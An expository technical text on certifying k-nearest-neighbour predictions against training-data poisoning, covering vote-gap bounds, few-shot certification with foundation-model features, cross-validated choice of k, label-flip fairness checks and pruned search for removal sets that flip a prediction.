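The vote-gap theorem has an upper limit that the removal check doesn't have. With k = 5, the best possible result is five votes to none, and the formula gives 2 however ties are broken. It gives 2 even if the nearest 1,000 points all share the predicted label. In that case, the removal check would certify the prediction against at least 995 removals, because five points with the predicted label would still be left to vote.

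The slides by Li and colleagues describe their method as more accurate than that of Jia and colleagues for the prediction step, which is true for an attacker whose points are already in the training set. This doesn't mean the vote-gap theorem is loose, because three altered points could still change the label even though the extra 993 removals are harmless. A user worried about altered points needs the smaller number.

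### The 2022 experiments at k = 5,000

Because of this ceiling, a useful vote-gap guarantee needs a large k. Jia and colleagues (AAAI 2022) used k = 5,000 on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certifying a prediction against 1,000 poisoned examples then requires a lead of about 2,000 votes. However, CIFAR10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so even if every neighbour had the correct label, the neighbourhood would have to include the whole class.

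They compared nearest neighbours with two defences that also rely on majority votes, but whose voters are trained classifiers:

- Bagging trains 1,000 classifiers on random samples of the training set, with 20 images per sample for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR10. Its guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.
- Deep Partition Aggregation, or partition voting, splits the training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. Jia and colleagues used 2,500 parts for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR10.

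To make the comparison fair, Jia and colleagues tuned the two defences to be about as accurate as nearest neighbours when there is no attack. Nearest neighbours then had higher certified accuracy on both datasets. They attribute this to the number of voters that one poisoned example can corrupt. It can corrupt one voter in nearest neighbours and two in partition voting, where a hash of each example's content decides its part, so altering an example can move it from one part to another. In bagging, it can corrupt every classifier whose sample contains it.

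The largest leads they report are for radius nearest neighbours, a variant in which every training point within a fixed distance r of the input votes. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than that of bagging and 40.8% higher than that of partition voting. These figures don't apply to ordinary k-nearest neighbours, because it doesn't support certifying test inputs jointly. Joint certification raised the variant's certified accuracy by 15.1% over certifying inputs one by one.

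Joint certification relies on counting votes. For example, two inputs may have different predicted labels, each leading by five votes, with ties going to the runner-up. Three changes can flip either prediction on its own. In the radius variant, three changes can add at most three votes to each runner-up, so flipping both predictions would also require removing at least two votes from each predicted label, or four in total. The attacker can remove only three, so at least one prediction stays the same. This argument fails when k is fixed, because an inserted point pushes out the farthest voter, and the predicted label can therefore lose a vote even if the attacker deletes nothing.

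Partition voting may be more robust than this comparison suggests. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) compares two kinds of certificate for partition voting against attackers who can only flip labels. The usual kind treats each voter as a black box and counts it as lost once a poisoned example reaches it. The other kind calculates how much poisoning each voter can withstand, and it certified substantially more when the number of parts was low or intermediate. In the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, a single kernel regression model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the amount of poisoning where the best ensemble had fallen to zero. Jia and colleagues used the black-box certificate, so part of the lead they measured may come from the certificate and not from the classifier.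 It is unclear how large that part is, since 2,500 and 500 parts may be too many for the better certificate to help much.

### Few labelled examples and better features

A plausible explanation for the gain that Jia and colleagues got from CLIP features is that these features put images of the same class close together, which makes the votes more one-sided and widens the gap. CLIP is a foundation model, a large model that a provider trains once on broad data and that others then use for many tasks. With such features, a user may need only a handful of labelled examples per class, which is called few-shot classification. But with five examples per class, few neighbours can vote, so the largest possible vote gap is very small.

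Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, get around this by using the distances themselves instead of votes. For each class, their classifier sorts the distances from x to the q labelled examples of that class, discards the t smallest and the t largest, and averages the rest:

$$R_c=\frac{1}{q-2t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{q-t} d_i^{\,c}$$

The prediction is the class with the smallest average. If an attacker alters j examples in a class, with j no larger than t, they raise the average most by turning the j smallest distances into very large ones, which moves the averaging window j places up the sorted list. They lower it most by turning the j largest distances into very small ones, which moves the window j places down. The prediction is safe if, however the attacker divides the altered examples among the classes, the highest possible average for the predicted class stays below the lowest possible average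 for every other class.

Suppose five pictures of dogs lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 from x, and five of cats at 4, 5, 10, 11 and 12. The five nearest pictures are three dogs and two cats, so with k = 5 the vote-gap theorem certifies nothing. With t = 2, FCert compares the middle distance in each class, which is 3 for dogs and 10 for cats. Altering one dog picture can raise the middle dog distance to at most 8, and altering one cat picture can lower the middle cat distance to no less than 5. Since 8 is below 10 and 3 is below 5, the prediction of dog survives any one alteration. An attacker who alters one picture in each class can make the distances 8 for dogs and 5 for cats, which changes the label. Wang and colleagues prove that one more poisoned example than FCert certifies is enough for some attack to change the prediction or produce a tie.

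They tested FCert on three image collections with features from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image model released by Meta. It had higher certified accuracy than k-nearest neighbours, bagging and partition voting, and without an attack it was about as accurate as standard few-shot methods. Its certified accuracy, which holds for every attack of a given size, was also higher than the standard methods' accuracy under one particular attack. With CLIP features on bird photographs, building the classifier took about 8 milliseconds, compared with 284 for bagging, and labelling an input took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 14. Like the CLIP result of Jia and colleagues, the guarantee applies only if nobody has tampered with the foundation model.

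CLIP can also compare an image with text, but FCert doesn't use this ability. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds the distance between the input and a description such as "a photo of a dog". Its classifier, LeFCert, weights the description according to the labelled examples. It also trims the distances used to compute that weight, so a few poisoned examples can't distort it much. The attacker can alter the examples but not the descriptions.

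They compared the methods with five classes, ten examples per class and three poisoned examples in total. The certified accuracies were:

| Image collection | k-nearest neighbours | Partition voting | FCert | LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 48% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 56% | 66% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 46% | 66% | 66% | 84% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 test inputs, so the gap between partition voting and FCert on CIFAR-FS is six images. LeFCert's lead over k-nearest neighbours is 18 to 24 images, which is less likely to be due to chance. With five poisoned examples, all four methods fell to zero. This is close to a built-in limit for FCert and LeFCert, because with ten examples per class they can trim at most four distances from each end, so the distance to a fifth poisoned example in the same class can be included in the average.

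Lai and colleagues also certify many inputs together against a shared budget, as Jia and colleagues did for the radius variant. With four poisoned examples on CIFAR-FS, this raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 90% to 94%. On Cora, a network of scientific papers classified by topic, it rose from 24% to 41%.

Another version of LeFCert still certified 48% of Tiered-ImageNet inputs with seven poisoned examples, but it assumes a weaker attacker, who can change each poisoned image only slightly. It was also very slow, taking about an hour for the 50 inputs.

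In both FCert and LeFCert, the number of distances to trim can be set from the number of examples per class alone. LeFCert's overall weight for the text was the same for all three image collections. Poisoned examples therefore can't influence either setting. If a user instead chose these settings by cross-validation on the labelled examples, as people usually choose k, poisoned examples could affect predictions indirectly through the settings, and the certificates would no longer cover the whole procedure.

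## Bounding which k cross-validation could select

The fixed-k check shows whether n removals can change an input's label at one value of k. But different removal sets may lead cross-validation to select different values of k, and there are too many sets to try them all. A verifier can instead compute a list that is certain to include every k cross-validation could select, then run the fixed-k check on each value.

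The full list of candidate k values always includes every k that cross-validation could select. A shorter list leaves fewer values on which the check can fail, but removing values safely requires bounds on the validation errors.

### Requiring the same label at every candidate k

In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues begin with the full list. Their quick certification repeats three steps for each candidate k:

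1. Find the label y that wins the vote among the k points nearest the input, and add it to a set of labels.
2. Take the k + n nearest points, delete n points labelled y, and count the votes again. If y no longer wins, stop with the verdict "unknown".
3. If the set now contains two different labels, stop with the verdict "unknown".

If the procedure reaches the end of the list, it certifies the prediction. The recount accounts for direct influence, and the comparison of labels accounts for indirect influence.

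The printed pseudocode finds the label y from the k + n nearest points, while the paper's text uses the k nearest. This makes no difference to the verdict. If y still beats every rival after losing n votes among the k + n nearest points, it also wins among the k nearest, because leaving out the n farthest points costs it at most n votes and can't give a rival any. With c_l(j) again standing for the number of points labelled l among the j nearest, the whole procedure comes down to one condition:

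$$c_y(k+n)-n > c_z(k+n)\quad\text{for every candidate } k \text{ and every other label } z$$

Equality is also enough if the tie-breaking rule favours y over z.

After any removal of up to n points, cross-validation on the remaining points selects some k from the list. The label is y at every k on the list, and the fixed-k check has shown that no such removal changes it. The prediction is therefore still y, so the certificate is sound.

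This proof does not depend on how cross-validation chooses k. The certificate holds for every division of the data into groups, so a user can reshuffle the data without needing a new certificate. It also holds however the software breaks ties between candidate values of k, and even if an attacker picks k directly. If the user chooses k on a separate validation set, an attacker can poison that entire set without affecting the certificate, as long as at most n of the voters are poisoned. The distance measure and the rule for tied votes must stay the same, and the list of candidates must include every k the software could use.

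Quick certification also takes little computation, because one outward pass through the sorted points covers every candidate k. On MNIST, with candidates up to 6,000 and n = 180, it needs the 6,180 nearest images and no cross-validation. Li and colleagues report that the check often takes less than a second, even on large datasets.

### Which inputs pass

If k = 1 is a candidate, the n + 1 nearest points must all have the predicted label, however many deletions the larger candidates can tolerate. An input can pass at the smallest and largest candidates and still fail at one in between. In the eleven-point example with n = 1, the input at 106 passes at k = 1 and k = 5 but fails at k = 3, because deleting the B at 105 leaves one B and two As among the three nearest points.

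With 1 and 3 as the candidates, the example is small enough to compare quick certification with the truth along the whole line:

| Position of the input | Prediction robust for n = 1? | Quick certification |
|---|---|---|
| below −3.5 | yes, B | certified |
| −3.5 to 2.5 | no | unknown |
| 2.5 to 53 | yes, B | certified |
| 53 to 96.5 | yes, B | unknown |
| 96.5 to 104.5 | no | unknown |
| above 104.5 | yes, B | unknown |

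Quick certification fails to certify any robust input to the right of 53, for the same reason as at 106. At k = 3, deleting one B gives A the majority, but cross-validation selects k = 3 only when 100 or 101 is missing.

Quick certification may be unable to certify a label with few training points for any input. With two labels, the winner must have at least n + k/2 points among the k + n nearest. If a training set has 1,000 records, the candidate values of k go up to 100 and n is 10, a label that appears on fewer than 60 records can never be certified this way, however tightly those records cluster around the input. This would be a serious limitation in tasks such as fraud detection, where the rare label matters most.

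### Bounding the validation errors

The 2022 method computes a shorter list of candidate k values. In their slides, Li and colleagues replace each candidate's single error with an interval that must contain the error after any permitted removal. Cross-validation can't select a candidate whose lowest possible error is above another candidate's highest possible error.

The interval comes from testing each training point in the role in which cross-validation hides it and asks the others to vote. Two questions matter for each such validation point:

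- **May it be misclassified?** Take its k + n nearest voters and delete n that have its true label. If the true label no longer wins, the answer is yes.
- **Must it be misclassified?** Take the same voters and delete n that have other labels, starting with the strongest rivals. If the true label still doesn't win, no removal can prevent the error.

Only points outside the validation point's own group can vote. An uncertain tie has to count as a possible error in one test and as a possible correct answer in the other, or the interval may be too narrow.

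Dividing the "must" count in each group by the group's size and averaging over the groups gives a lower bound on the error, LB(k). The "may" counts give an upper bound, UB(k), in the same way. The verifier finds the smallest upper bound among all candidates and keeps

$$\{\,k : \mathrm{LB}(k)\le \min_{s}\mathrm{UB}(s)\,\}$$

This is the set of selectable k. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, illustrate the rule with four candidates:

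| Candidate | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| k₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |
| k₃ | 0.3 | 0.4 | no |
| k₄ | 0.3 | 0.5 | no |

The smallest upper bound on the error is 0.2, for k₁. The error for k₃ and k₄ is at least 0.3 no matter how the data is poisoned, so cross-validation cannot select either.

To prove this in general, let s be the candidate with the smallest upper bound, and let k be a candidate that the rule discards. After any permitted removal, the error of k is at least LB(k), LB(k) is greater than UB(s), and UB(s) is at least the error of s. So s always has a lower error than k, and cross-validation never selects k. The rule keeps a candidate whose lower bound equals the smallest upper bound, because that candidate could tie with s and win under the software's tie-breaking rule.

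The verifier then runs the fixed-k check on every k it has kept, and certifies the prediction if the label is always the default one. For a given training set and n, it computes the set of kept k values once and reuses it for every input. However, the certificate now depends on how the software selects k. It holds only for one division into groups and for the rule that selects the k with the lowest average error. If the software instead selected the largest k whose error was within one percentage point of the lowest, the verifier would have to add that point to the smallest upper bound before discarding any k.

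### Removed points also leave the error count

In the eleven-point example with leave-one-out and n = 1, all eleven points may be misclassified at k = 1, but only the A at 0 must be misclassified. Its two nearest neighbours are both Bs, so its nearest neighbour is still a B after any one point is removed. At k = 3, the seven points that may be misclassified are the A at 0 and the six points in the right clump. The three As must be misclassified, because each has at least three Bs among its four nearest neighbours.

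These counts give an error range of 1/11 to 11/11 for k = 1 and 3/11 to 7/11 for k = 3, but the minimum for k = 3 is wrong. Removing the point at 100 leaves two errors out of 10 at k = 3, for the As at 0 and 101, and 2/10 is less than 3/11.

The "must" test checked whether the point at 100 could be classified correctly after losing a voter, but not whether the point itself could be removed, in which case cross-validation no longer tests it. The upper bound has a similar problem. Removing the point at −7 leaves seven errors at k = 3 among ten points instead of eleven, so the error rate is 7/10, which is higher than 7/11.

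The remedy for leave-one-out is to assume that all n removed points came from the "must" list when computing the lower bound, and that none of them came from the "may" list when computing the upper bound. For N training points, this gives

$$\mathrm{LB}(k)=\frac{\max(0,\ \text{must}_k-n)}{N-n},\qquad \mathrm{UB}(k)=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{may}_k}{N-n}\right)$$

| k | May | Must | Interval without the correction | Corrected interval | True range |
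|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1/11 to 11/11 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4/10 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3/11 to 7/11 | 2/10 to 7/10 | 2/10 to 7/10 |

The verifier keeps both values of k here with or without the correction, but the correction can change the outcome in other cases. Suppose 11 points are certain to be misclassified at one candidate k, and at most 10 can be misclassified at another. Without the correction, the verifier discards the first candidate. But with n = 2, removing two of those 11 points could leave the first candidate with 9 errors while the second still has 10. Cross-validation would then select the first candidate, which the verifier never checked.

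With p-fold cross-validation, the groups shrink by different amounts depending on where the removed points were. When they recompute cross-validation for a particular removal set, Li and colleagues take the removed points out of both the error lists and the groups, so sound intervals have to allow for both changes. If r_j points leave group j, the lower bound for that group is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \text{must}_{k,j}-r_j)}{|G_j|-r_j}$$

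and the verifier needs the smallest average over all ways of dividing n removals among the groups.

A simpler program could let each group lose n points, which is sound but gives a looser bound. For example, if MNIST is divided into ten groups of 6,000 with 300 certain errors in each, the uncorrected lower bound on the error rate is 5%. The bound falls to about 4.7% if the groups share a total of 180 removals, but to 2.1% if each group can lose 180, and far more candidates for k would remain.

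### Why the intervals are wide

The corrected interval for k = 3 matches the true range, but the one for k = 1 is much too wide. Removing any one point causes at most four errors at k = 1, yet the upper bound allows every remaining point to be wrong.

This happens because the intervals use the worst removal for each validation point separately. For example, the point at −7 is misclassified if −3 is missing, the point at 5 if 2 is missing, and the point at 93 if 96 is missing. Misclassifying all eight points that k = 1 classifies correctly would take eight different removals, and the attacker has only one. The intervals count all eight errors because they are computed without checking whether a single removal set could cause them together.

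The verifier also loses information when it compares two candidates. Suppose one candidate makes 5 errors and another makes 7, the worst removal raises these to 8 and 10, and the first always makes two fewer errors than the second. The ranges 5 to 8 and 7 to 10 overlap, so the verifier keeps both. Bounding the difference between the two candidates' errors directly would avoid this, but it would take more work because the verifier would have to compare candidates in pairs.

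Even knowing exactly which values of k cross-validation could select would leave some robust predictions uncertified. In the example, cross-validation can select either k = 1 or k = 3. The fixed-k check at k = 3 covers every possible removal, including those after which cross-validation would select k = 1. The interval method therefore fails on the same inputs to the right of 53 as quick certification.

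The smallest candidates are the hardest to exclude. At k = 1, a point is certain to be misclassified only if none of its n + 1 nearest voters has its true label. With two labels, such a point can be safe from misclassification at a larger value k′ only if at most k′/2 of its k′ + n nearest voters have the wrong label. At least n + 1 of them do, so k′ must be at least 2n + 2. Every point certain to be misclassified at k = 1 could therefore also be misclassified at any candidate from 2 to 2n + 1, so none of these candidates can exclude k = 1. With n = 180, only candidates above 361 could.

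This is unfortunate because the fixed-k check is also strictest at k = 1. The intervals are better at ruling out large values of k that blur the classes together and make many guaranteed errors.

### The version for flipped labels

The fairness paper by Li and colleagues applies the same method to training data that may contain systematically wrong labels, for example because past decisions unfairly marked members of a minority group as bad credit risks. The analysis tests whether a prediction would stay the same if up to n training labels were corrected and k were selected again after each set of corrections. Because nobody knows which labels are wrong, it has to cover every choice of at most n points and, if there are more than two possible labels, every new label for each of those points.

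Flipping a label moves no points, so the k nearest neighbours stay the same and only their votes change. This makes the tests simpler than they are for removals:

- An input keeps its label y at a given k if y leads every rival by more than 2n votes, because each flip can take one vote from y and give it to a rival.
- A validation point may be misclassified if flipping n of its true label's votes to the strongest rival makes the true label lose.
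- A validation point must be misclassified if no n flips in favour of its true label make that label win.

With several labels, the "must" test has to spread the flips among the true label's rivals. In one of the paper's examples, n = 2 and the ten neighbours give two rival labels 4 votes each and the true label 2. Flipping two votes from one rival to the true label would leave the true label tied with the other rival at 4. Flipping one vote from each rival gives the true label 4 votes and the rivals 3 each, so the error is avoidable.

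Li and colleagues express this as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and run two quick tests first to avoid solving it up to 50,000 times. Counting votes also works. After n flips the true label has n more votes, and it wins if n flips are enough to bring every rival below that total. Suppose the true label has 2 votes and its rivals have 6 and 2. Two flips would raise the true label to 4, but the largest rival would have to lose three votes to fall below that, so two flips can't prevent the error.

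The groups keep their sizes, so the correction for shrinking groups isn't needed. A different correction is needed because the published tests flip only the voters' labels, and the validation point's own label might be one of the wrong ones. Suppose every point in a training set has the label B, with k = 3 and n = 1. No single flip among three Bs changes their majority, so the "may" count is zero. But if the flipped label belongs to the validation point, its neighbours still vote B and cross-validation counts an error.

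Allowing n fewer errors at the lower end and n more at the upper end closes this gap. On the largest dataset in the paper, 50 flipped labels among 48,842 records move each end by about 0.1 percentage points, so the correction would probably change few verdicts there. The smallest dataset has 52 records, so one flip moves each end by almost two percentage points.

### Changing the input as well

The paper also combines flipped labels with two tests of individual fairness. One requires the predicted label to stay the same when a protected attribute of the input, such as gender or race, changes. The stricter test also allows every unprotected numerical attribute to change by up to 1% of its range.

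A changed input may have different neighbours, and there can be infinitely many changed inputs. Li and colleagues therefore bound the distance from each training point to all of them at once. If attribute i of the input may change by up to ε_i, its distance from a training point t lies between

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \max(|x_i-t_i|-\epsilon_i,\,0)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\sum_i (|x_i-t_i|+\epsilon_i)^2}$$

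They then compare the intervals much as they do for validation errors. In their example with k = 3, the largest possible distances of five training points are 29.4, 34.1, 39.3, 41.2 and 90.5. The third smallest is 39.3, so at least three points are always within that distance. The fifth point is always at least 85.5 away, so it can never vote. The fourth may be as close as 37.2, so the analysis must consider every choice of three voters from the first four.

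Li and colleagues tested the method on six datasets about people. The table gives the share of test inputs certified when gender is the protected attribute:

| Dataset | Records | n | Flipped labels only | Plus changed gender | Plus small changes to other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Student (academic performance) | 649 | 1 | 60.0% | 44.6% | 32.3% |
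| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Compas (reoffending risk) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Default (loan default) | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Adult (earnings) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 43.6% |

On the two smallest datasets, Salary and Student, they could also try every set of flips. For flipped labels alone, 50.0% of the Salary predictions and 70.8% of the Student predictions were robust. The method certified two thirds of these on Salary and about 85% on Student. It took 0.2 seconds per input on both datasets, while trying every set took 1.7 seconds on Salary and 23 seconds on Student. Salary has so few records that its percentages must come from a handful of test inputs.

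On Adult, also requiring the label to survive a change of gender lowers the certified share by 24 percentage points, compared with 11 for a change of race. The larger drop may mean that the classifier relies more on gender, but it may also partly reflect a looser analysis, because more training points become possible neighbours. Since an uncertified prediction may still be fair, distinguishing these explanations would require falsifying individual predictions.

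### Choosing the candidate values of k

The results for flipped labels depend heavily on which values of k are candidates. For any k below 2n, n flips can always give the true label a majority, so no validation error is certain and the lower bound on the error is zero. The interval method can therefore never discard such a k. No prediction can pass the fixed-k test at such a k either, because the test requires a lead of more than 2n votes and the k neighbours cast fewer than 2n. So a single candidate below 2n makes every verdict "unknown".

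Li and colleagues describe a candidate range for k that starts at 1. If their tool applies the published tests, the positive rates on Default and Adult, where n = 50, are possible only if the candidates in those experiments started at around 100. The choice of range would then be a large part of why certification was possible.

For removals, small candidate values of k don't rule out certification, but leaving them out still helps certify more inputs. In the eleven-point example with n = 1, replacing the candidates 1 and 3 with 3 and 5 lets quick certification cover every input below 53. This includes the input at 0.2, although its label is now B. With k = 5 as the only candidate, quick certification covers the whole line.

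The validation error does not reveal the drawback of this, because leave-one-out makes three errors at both k = 1 and k = 5. At k = 1 the misclassified points are the A at 0 and its two nearest Bs, while at k = 5 they are the three As. The classifier with k = 5 predicts B everywhere, which makes its predictions easy to certify but means it never identifies the rarer label.

Leaving out large candidates, by contrast, helps rare labels, which can't win a vote among thousands of neighbours. It also reduces the distance from which points can influence the prediction. A user who wants to certify predictions of a rare label may therefore need a narrow range of candidates, large enough for clean neighbours to outvote n poisoned points but small compared with the number of examples of that label.

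A suitable range of candidate k values can also extend the guarantee to other attacks. Jia and colleagues' vote-gap theorem covers insertions, removals and alterations, but only for one fixed k. If the theorem guarantees the same label at every candidate k under n changes of any kind, then by the argument behind quick certification, the label holds whichever candidate the software selects. This requires every candidate to be greater than 2n, or at least 2n if ties favour the predicted label.

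The user has to choose the range of k without consulting the untrusted data. If the user drops small values because their validation errors were high, then certifies predictions over the rest, the poisoned points have influenced the range. A different training set might have led to a different range, which the certificate wouldn't cover. The user can safely base the choice on the size of the dataset, the threshold n, and experience with trusted data from a similar source.

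## Pruning the poisoned subsets and searching for one that flips the prediction

With 1 and 3 as the candidate values of k and n = 1, quick certification returns "unknown" for the inputs at 106 and 100.4 in the eleven-point example, although the prediction at 106 is robust and the one at 100.4 is not. To tell them apart, a verifier has to test actual removal sets, and the number of these sets makes that difficult.

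### How many removal sets there are

A training set of N points has

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{N}{i}$$

removal sets that delete at least one and at most n points. The 2022 slides by Li and colleagues show this growth with just four points, which give 10 sets for n = 2 and 14 for n = 3. On the datasets that they used for testing, the numbers grow much faster:

| Training set | Points | n | Removal sets |
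|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven-point example | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Eleven-point example | 11 | 2 | 66 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 135 | 2 | 9,180 |
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 410,175 |
| Digits (small images of digits) | 1,617 | 16 | about 10³⁸ |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | about 10⁵³⁰ |

Li and colleagues use full enumeration as their baseline. On Iris with n = 2, it took 3,086 seconds per input on average, or about a third of a second per removal set. At that rate, n = 3 would take about 38 hours per input. On MNIST, enumeration would take about 10⁵²¹ seconds even at a billion removal sets per second.

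Grouping removal sets by the labels they delete can shrink the problem. Suppose three neighbours have the labels a, a and b. There are six ways to delete one or two of them, but only four label counts: one a, one b, two a's, or one of each. At a fixed k, these counts are enough to find the worst possible vote.

Label counts alone don't determine which k cross-validation selects. In the eleven-point example, deleting the A at 0 leaves the same label counts as deleting the A at 101, but the first deletion keeps k at 1 and the second changes it to 3. Li and colleagues therefore use label counts only to decide which removal sets to skip, and test the remaining sets point by point.

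### The pruning rule

For each candidate k, the verifier first computes the minimal violating removal m, which is the fewest deletions near the input that can change its label at that k. If m is greater than n, no permitted removal set can change the label at this k, so the verifier adds nothing to its list. Otherwise it lists every removal set made up of

- at least m of the k + n points nearest the input, and
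- any other points in the training set, as long as the total is at most n.

The second group has to be unrestricted because points far from the input can still affect which k cross-validation selects.

For a given k, the number of sets on the list is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{k+n}{i}\sum_{j=0}^{n-i}\binom{N-k-n}{j}$$

With 135 points, n = 2, k = 3 and m = 1, the neighbourhood has five points, leaving 130 others. Pruning leaves the sets that contain one neighbour alone (5 sets), one neighbour and one distant point (5 × 130 = 650), or two neighbours (10). These make up 665 of the 9,180 sets, or about 7%.

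The saving depends heavily on both k and m. With 135 points and n = 2, the list has the following lengths:

| Candidate k | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,180 | 402 | 3 |
| 3 | 9,180 | 665 | 10 |
| 13 | 9,180 | 1,920 | 105 |

The last row matters because Li and colleagues let k go up to a tenth of the training set, which is 13 for Iris. If m is 1 at every candidate k, each list contains all the sets on the lists for smaller k, so merging them leaves 1,920 different sets. A program that processed the 13 lists separately would make 15,236 runs, more than full enumeration needs. The published algorithm avoids this by merging the lists into one set, which removes duplicates.

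The published rule counts neighbours of any label. This is necessary with three or more labels, because deleting a point with a third label can make room for one more vote for the strongest rival. With two labels, the rule could be stricter and count only neighbours with the predicted label y. Deleting a point with the rival label never weakens y, so a set that changes the vote must include at least m neighbours labelled y.

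### Two inputs that quick certification leaves open

At 106, the default prediction is B. The two nearest points are both Bs, so at k = 1 no single deletion can change the label. At k = 3, one deletion is enough, and the four nearest points are 105, 108, 101 and 100. Pruning therefore reduces the eleven removal sets to four:

| Point deleted | k selected | Voters | Label at 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
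| 105 | 1 | 108 | B |
| 108 | 1 | 105 | B |
| 101 | 3 | 105, 108, 100 | B |
| 100 | 3 | 105, 108, 101 | B |

The label is B every time, so the search certifies the prediction, which quick certification couldn't do without running cross-validation.

At 100.4, the default prediction is A. Again, a single deletion cannot change it at k = 1 but can at k = 3, and the list has four sets, containing 100, 101, 96 and 105 respectively. Deleting 100 makes cross-validation select k = 3. The voters are then 101, 96 and 105, and the label is B. The search stops and returns the point at 100 as evidence that the prediction is not robust.

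### From the list to a verdict

The complete procedure of Li and colleagues runs in this order:

1. Run quick certification, and return "certified" if it succeeds.
2. Run cross-validation on the whole training set to get the default prediction.
3. Generate the removal sets that survive pruning.
4. Take one of them, delete its points, select k again and label the input. If the label differs from the default, return "falsified" together with the removal set.
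5. Repeat step 4 until no sets are left, and then return "certified". If time runs out first, return "unknown".

In their experiments the limit was 30 minutes per input. Most of that time goes into selecting k again.

A "falsified" verdict is reliable because it comes from running the real procedure on a real subset of the data, regardless of how the search found that subset or whether the pruning was correct. Anyone with the training set, the division into groups and the tie rules can repeat the run.

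A "certified" verdict from step 5 depends on the pruning keeping every removal set that could change the label. Suppose a removal set R changes the label, and let k be the value that cross-validation selects after R is removed. Points beyond the k + n nearest never vote, so R must contain at least m of those k + n points for the label at that k to differ from the default. R also has at most n points, so it is on the list for that k. If the search tests every listed set without finding a change, no such R exists.

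This argument also shows that the procedure is complete. With no time limit, it certifies every robust prediction and falsifies every other one, as full enumeration does. With a time limit, it can leave either kind undecided. A search that stops early has checked only cases that can occur, but not all of them, whereas an over-approximation covers every case that can occur and may include some that cannot.

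### When the list is too long to finish

Pruning can make an exhaustive search feasible at large n, but only in very narrow circumstances. Suppose that n = 180 on MNIST and the label can change only at the candidate k = 1. If the minimal violating removal is exactly 180, all 180 deletions must come from the 181 nearest points, so there are only 181 sets to test. If the minimum is 179, one deletion can be anywhere in the training set, and there are about 974 million sets. Testing them at a thousand runs per second would take 11 days. If the minimum is 180 at k = 3 instead, there are about a million sets.

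When k is large, requiring each set to contain a small minimum number of neighbours prunes almost nothing. The largest candidate k for MNIST is 6,000, so the neighbourhood contains 6,180 points, or about a tenth of the data. A typical set of 180 points contains 18 or 19 of them by chance, so requiring at least one neighbour, or even ten, discards very few sets. Li and colleagues write that the reduced list is often much smaller than the full one, which is easy to believe for Iris. On MNIST, the reduced list would be far too long to search even if it were a billion times shorter than the full one.

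At n = 180, Li and colleagues certified 75% of MNIST inputs, all by quick certification. The search falsified another 23% and left 2% unknown.

At n = 1, by contrast, the search falsified nothing and left 10% unknown. A smaller threshold shortens the list, but it also leaves fewer sets, or none, that can change the label. If none can, the search has to reach the end of the list to certify the input, and even at n = 1 it apparently couldn't do so within 30 minutes. At n = 180, an enormous number of sets may change the label, and the search needs to find only one.

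### Which removal sets to try first

So when n is large, the search can succeed only if it reaches a violating set early. The paper by Li and colleagues doesn't give a search order; its pseudocode takes "a subset" from the list and tests it. The homepage of the first author, Yannan Li, lists the paper but no code for it. The program must have used some order, and it probably generated sets as it went, because on MNIST it can't have built the whole list first.

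An ordinary loop would have worked rather well. The tool is written in Python, whose standard routine for listing combinations starts with the first m items it receives. If those items are the input's neighbours sorted by distance, the first set for k = 1 is the m nearest points. These are the right points to delete, because they all carry the predicted label and the next point doesn't. If cross-validation still selects k = 1 after the deletion, the first run flips the prediction.

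This is a guess about the program, but it would help explain the results on Letter, which has 18,999 training examples of printed capital letters. With n = 190, Li and colleagues falsified 94.4% of the test inputs, and the average time was 4 seconds per input, so the search must have found violating sets almost immediately. Choosing randomly from all sets of 190 points would be much less likely to do this, because a random set would typically contain only about two of the 191 points nearest the input.

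The search could start with the k that cross-validation selects on the full data. If m deletions are enough to change the label at that k, the verifier deletes m points with the predicted label from among the k + m nearest and reruns cross-validation once. If the selected k stays the same, the prediction is falsified. If it changes, the verifier can try another set of m points, since several sets may change the label equally well at the original k.

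Inputs that survive this attack are harder, because a violating set must then make cross-validation select a different k. The verifier could look for a candidate k that needs fewer than n deletions near the input, and use the remaining deletions on points whose removal lowers that candidate's validation error relative to the current k's. For the input 100.4, removing the point at 100 both takes away a vote for A and makes k = 3 the better choice.

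The published method does not solve the problem of finding such combinations efficiently, and relies on a time limit to end long searches. A "falsified" rate therefore depends on the search order as well as on the data, so another program with the same pruning rule could leave more or fewer inputs unknown.

### When one candidate k already gives another label

If the label at some candidate k already differs from the default prediction, m is zero there and every removal set satisfies the pruning rule. The list is then as long as the one for full enumeration.

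For the input at 0.2, where k = 3 gives B instead of A, all eleven removal sets stay on the list. Three of the eleven change the label, so the search soon finds one. The search takes longer when the prediction is robust but a k that cross-validation could never select gives a different label, because it must go through every removal set before it can certify the input.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the case but call it rare, and they report that it never occurred in their experiments. Inputs that pass quick certification have the same label at every candidate k by definition, so if no other input had a minimum of zero, every test input in all six datasets had one label across the whole range of k.

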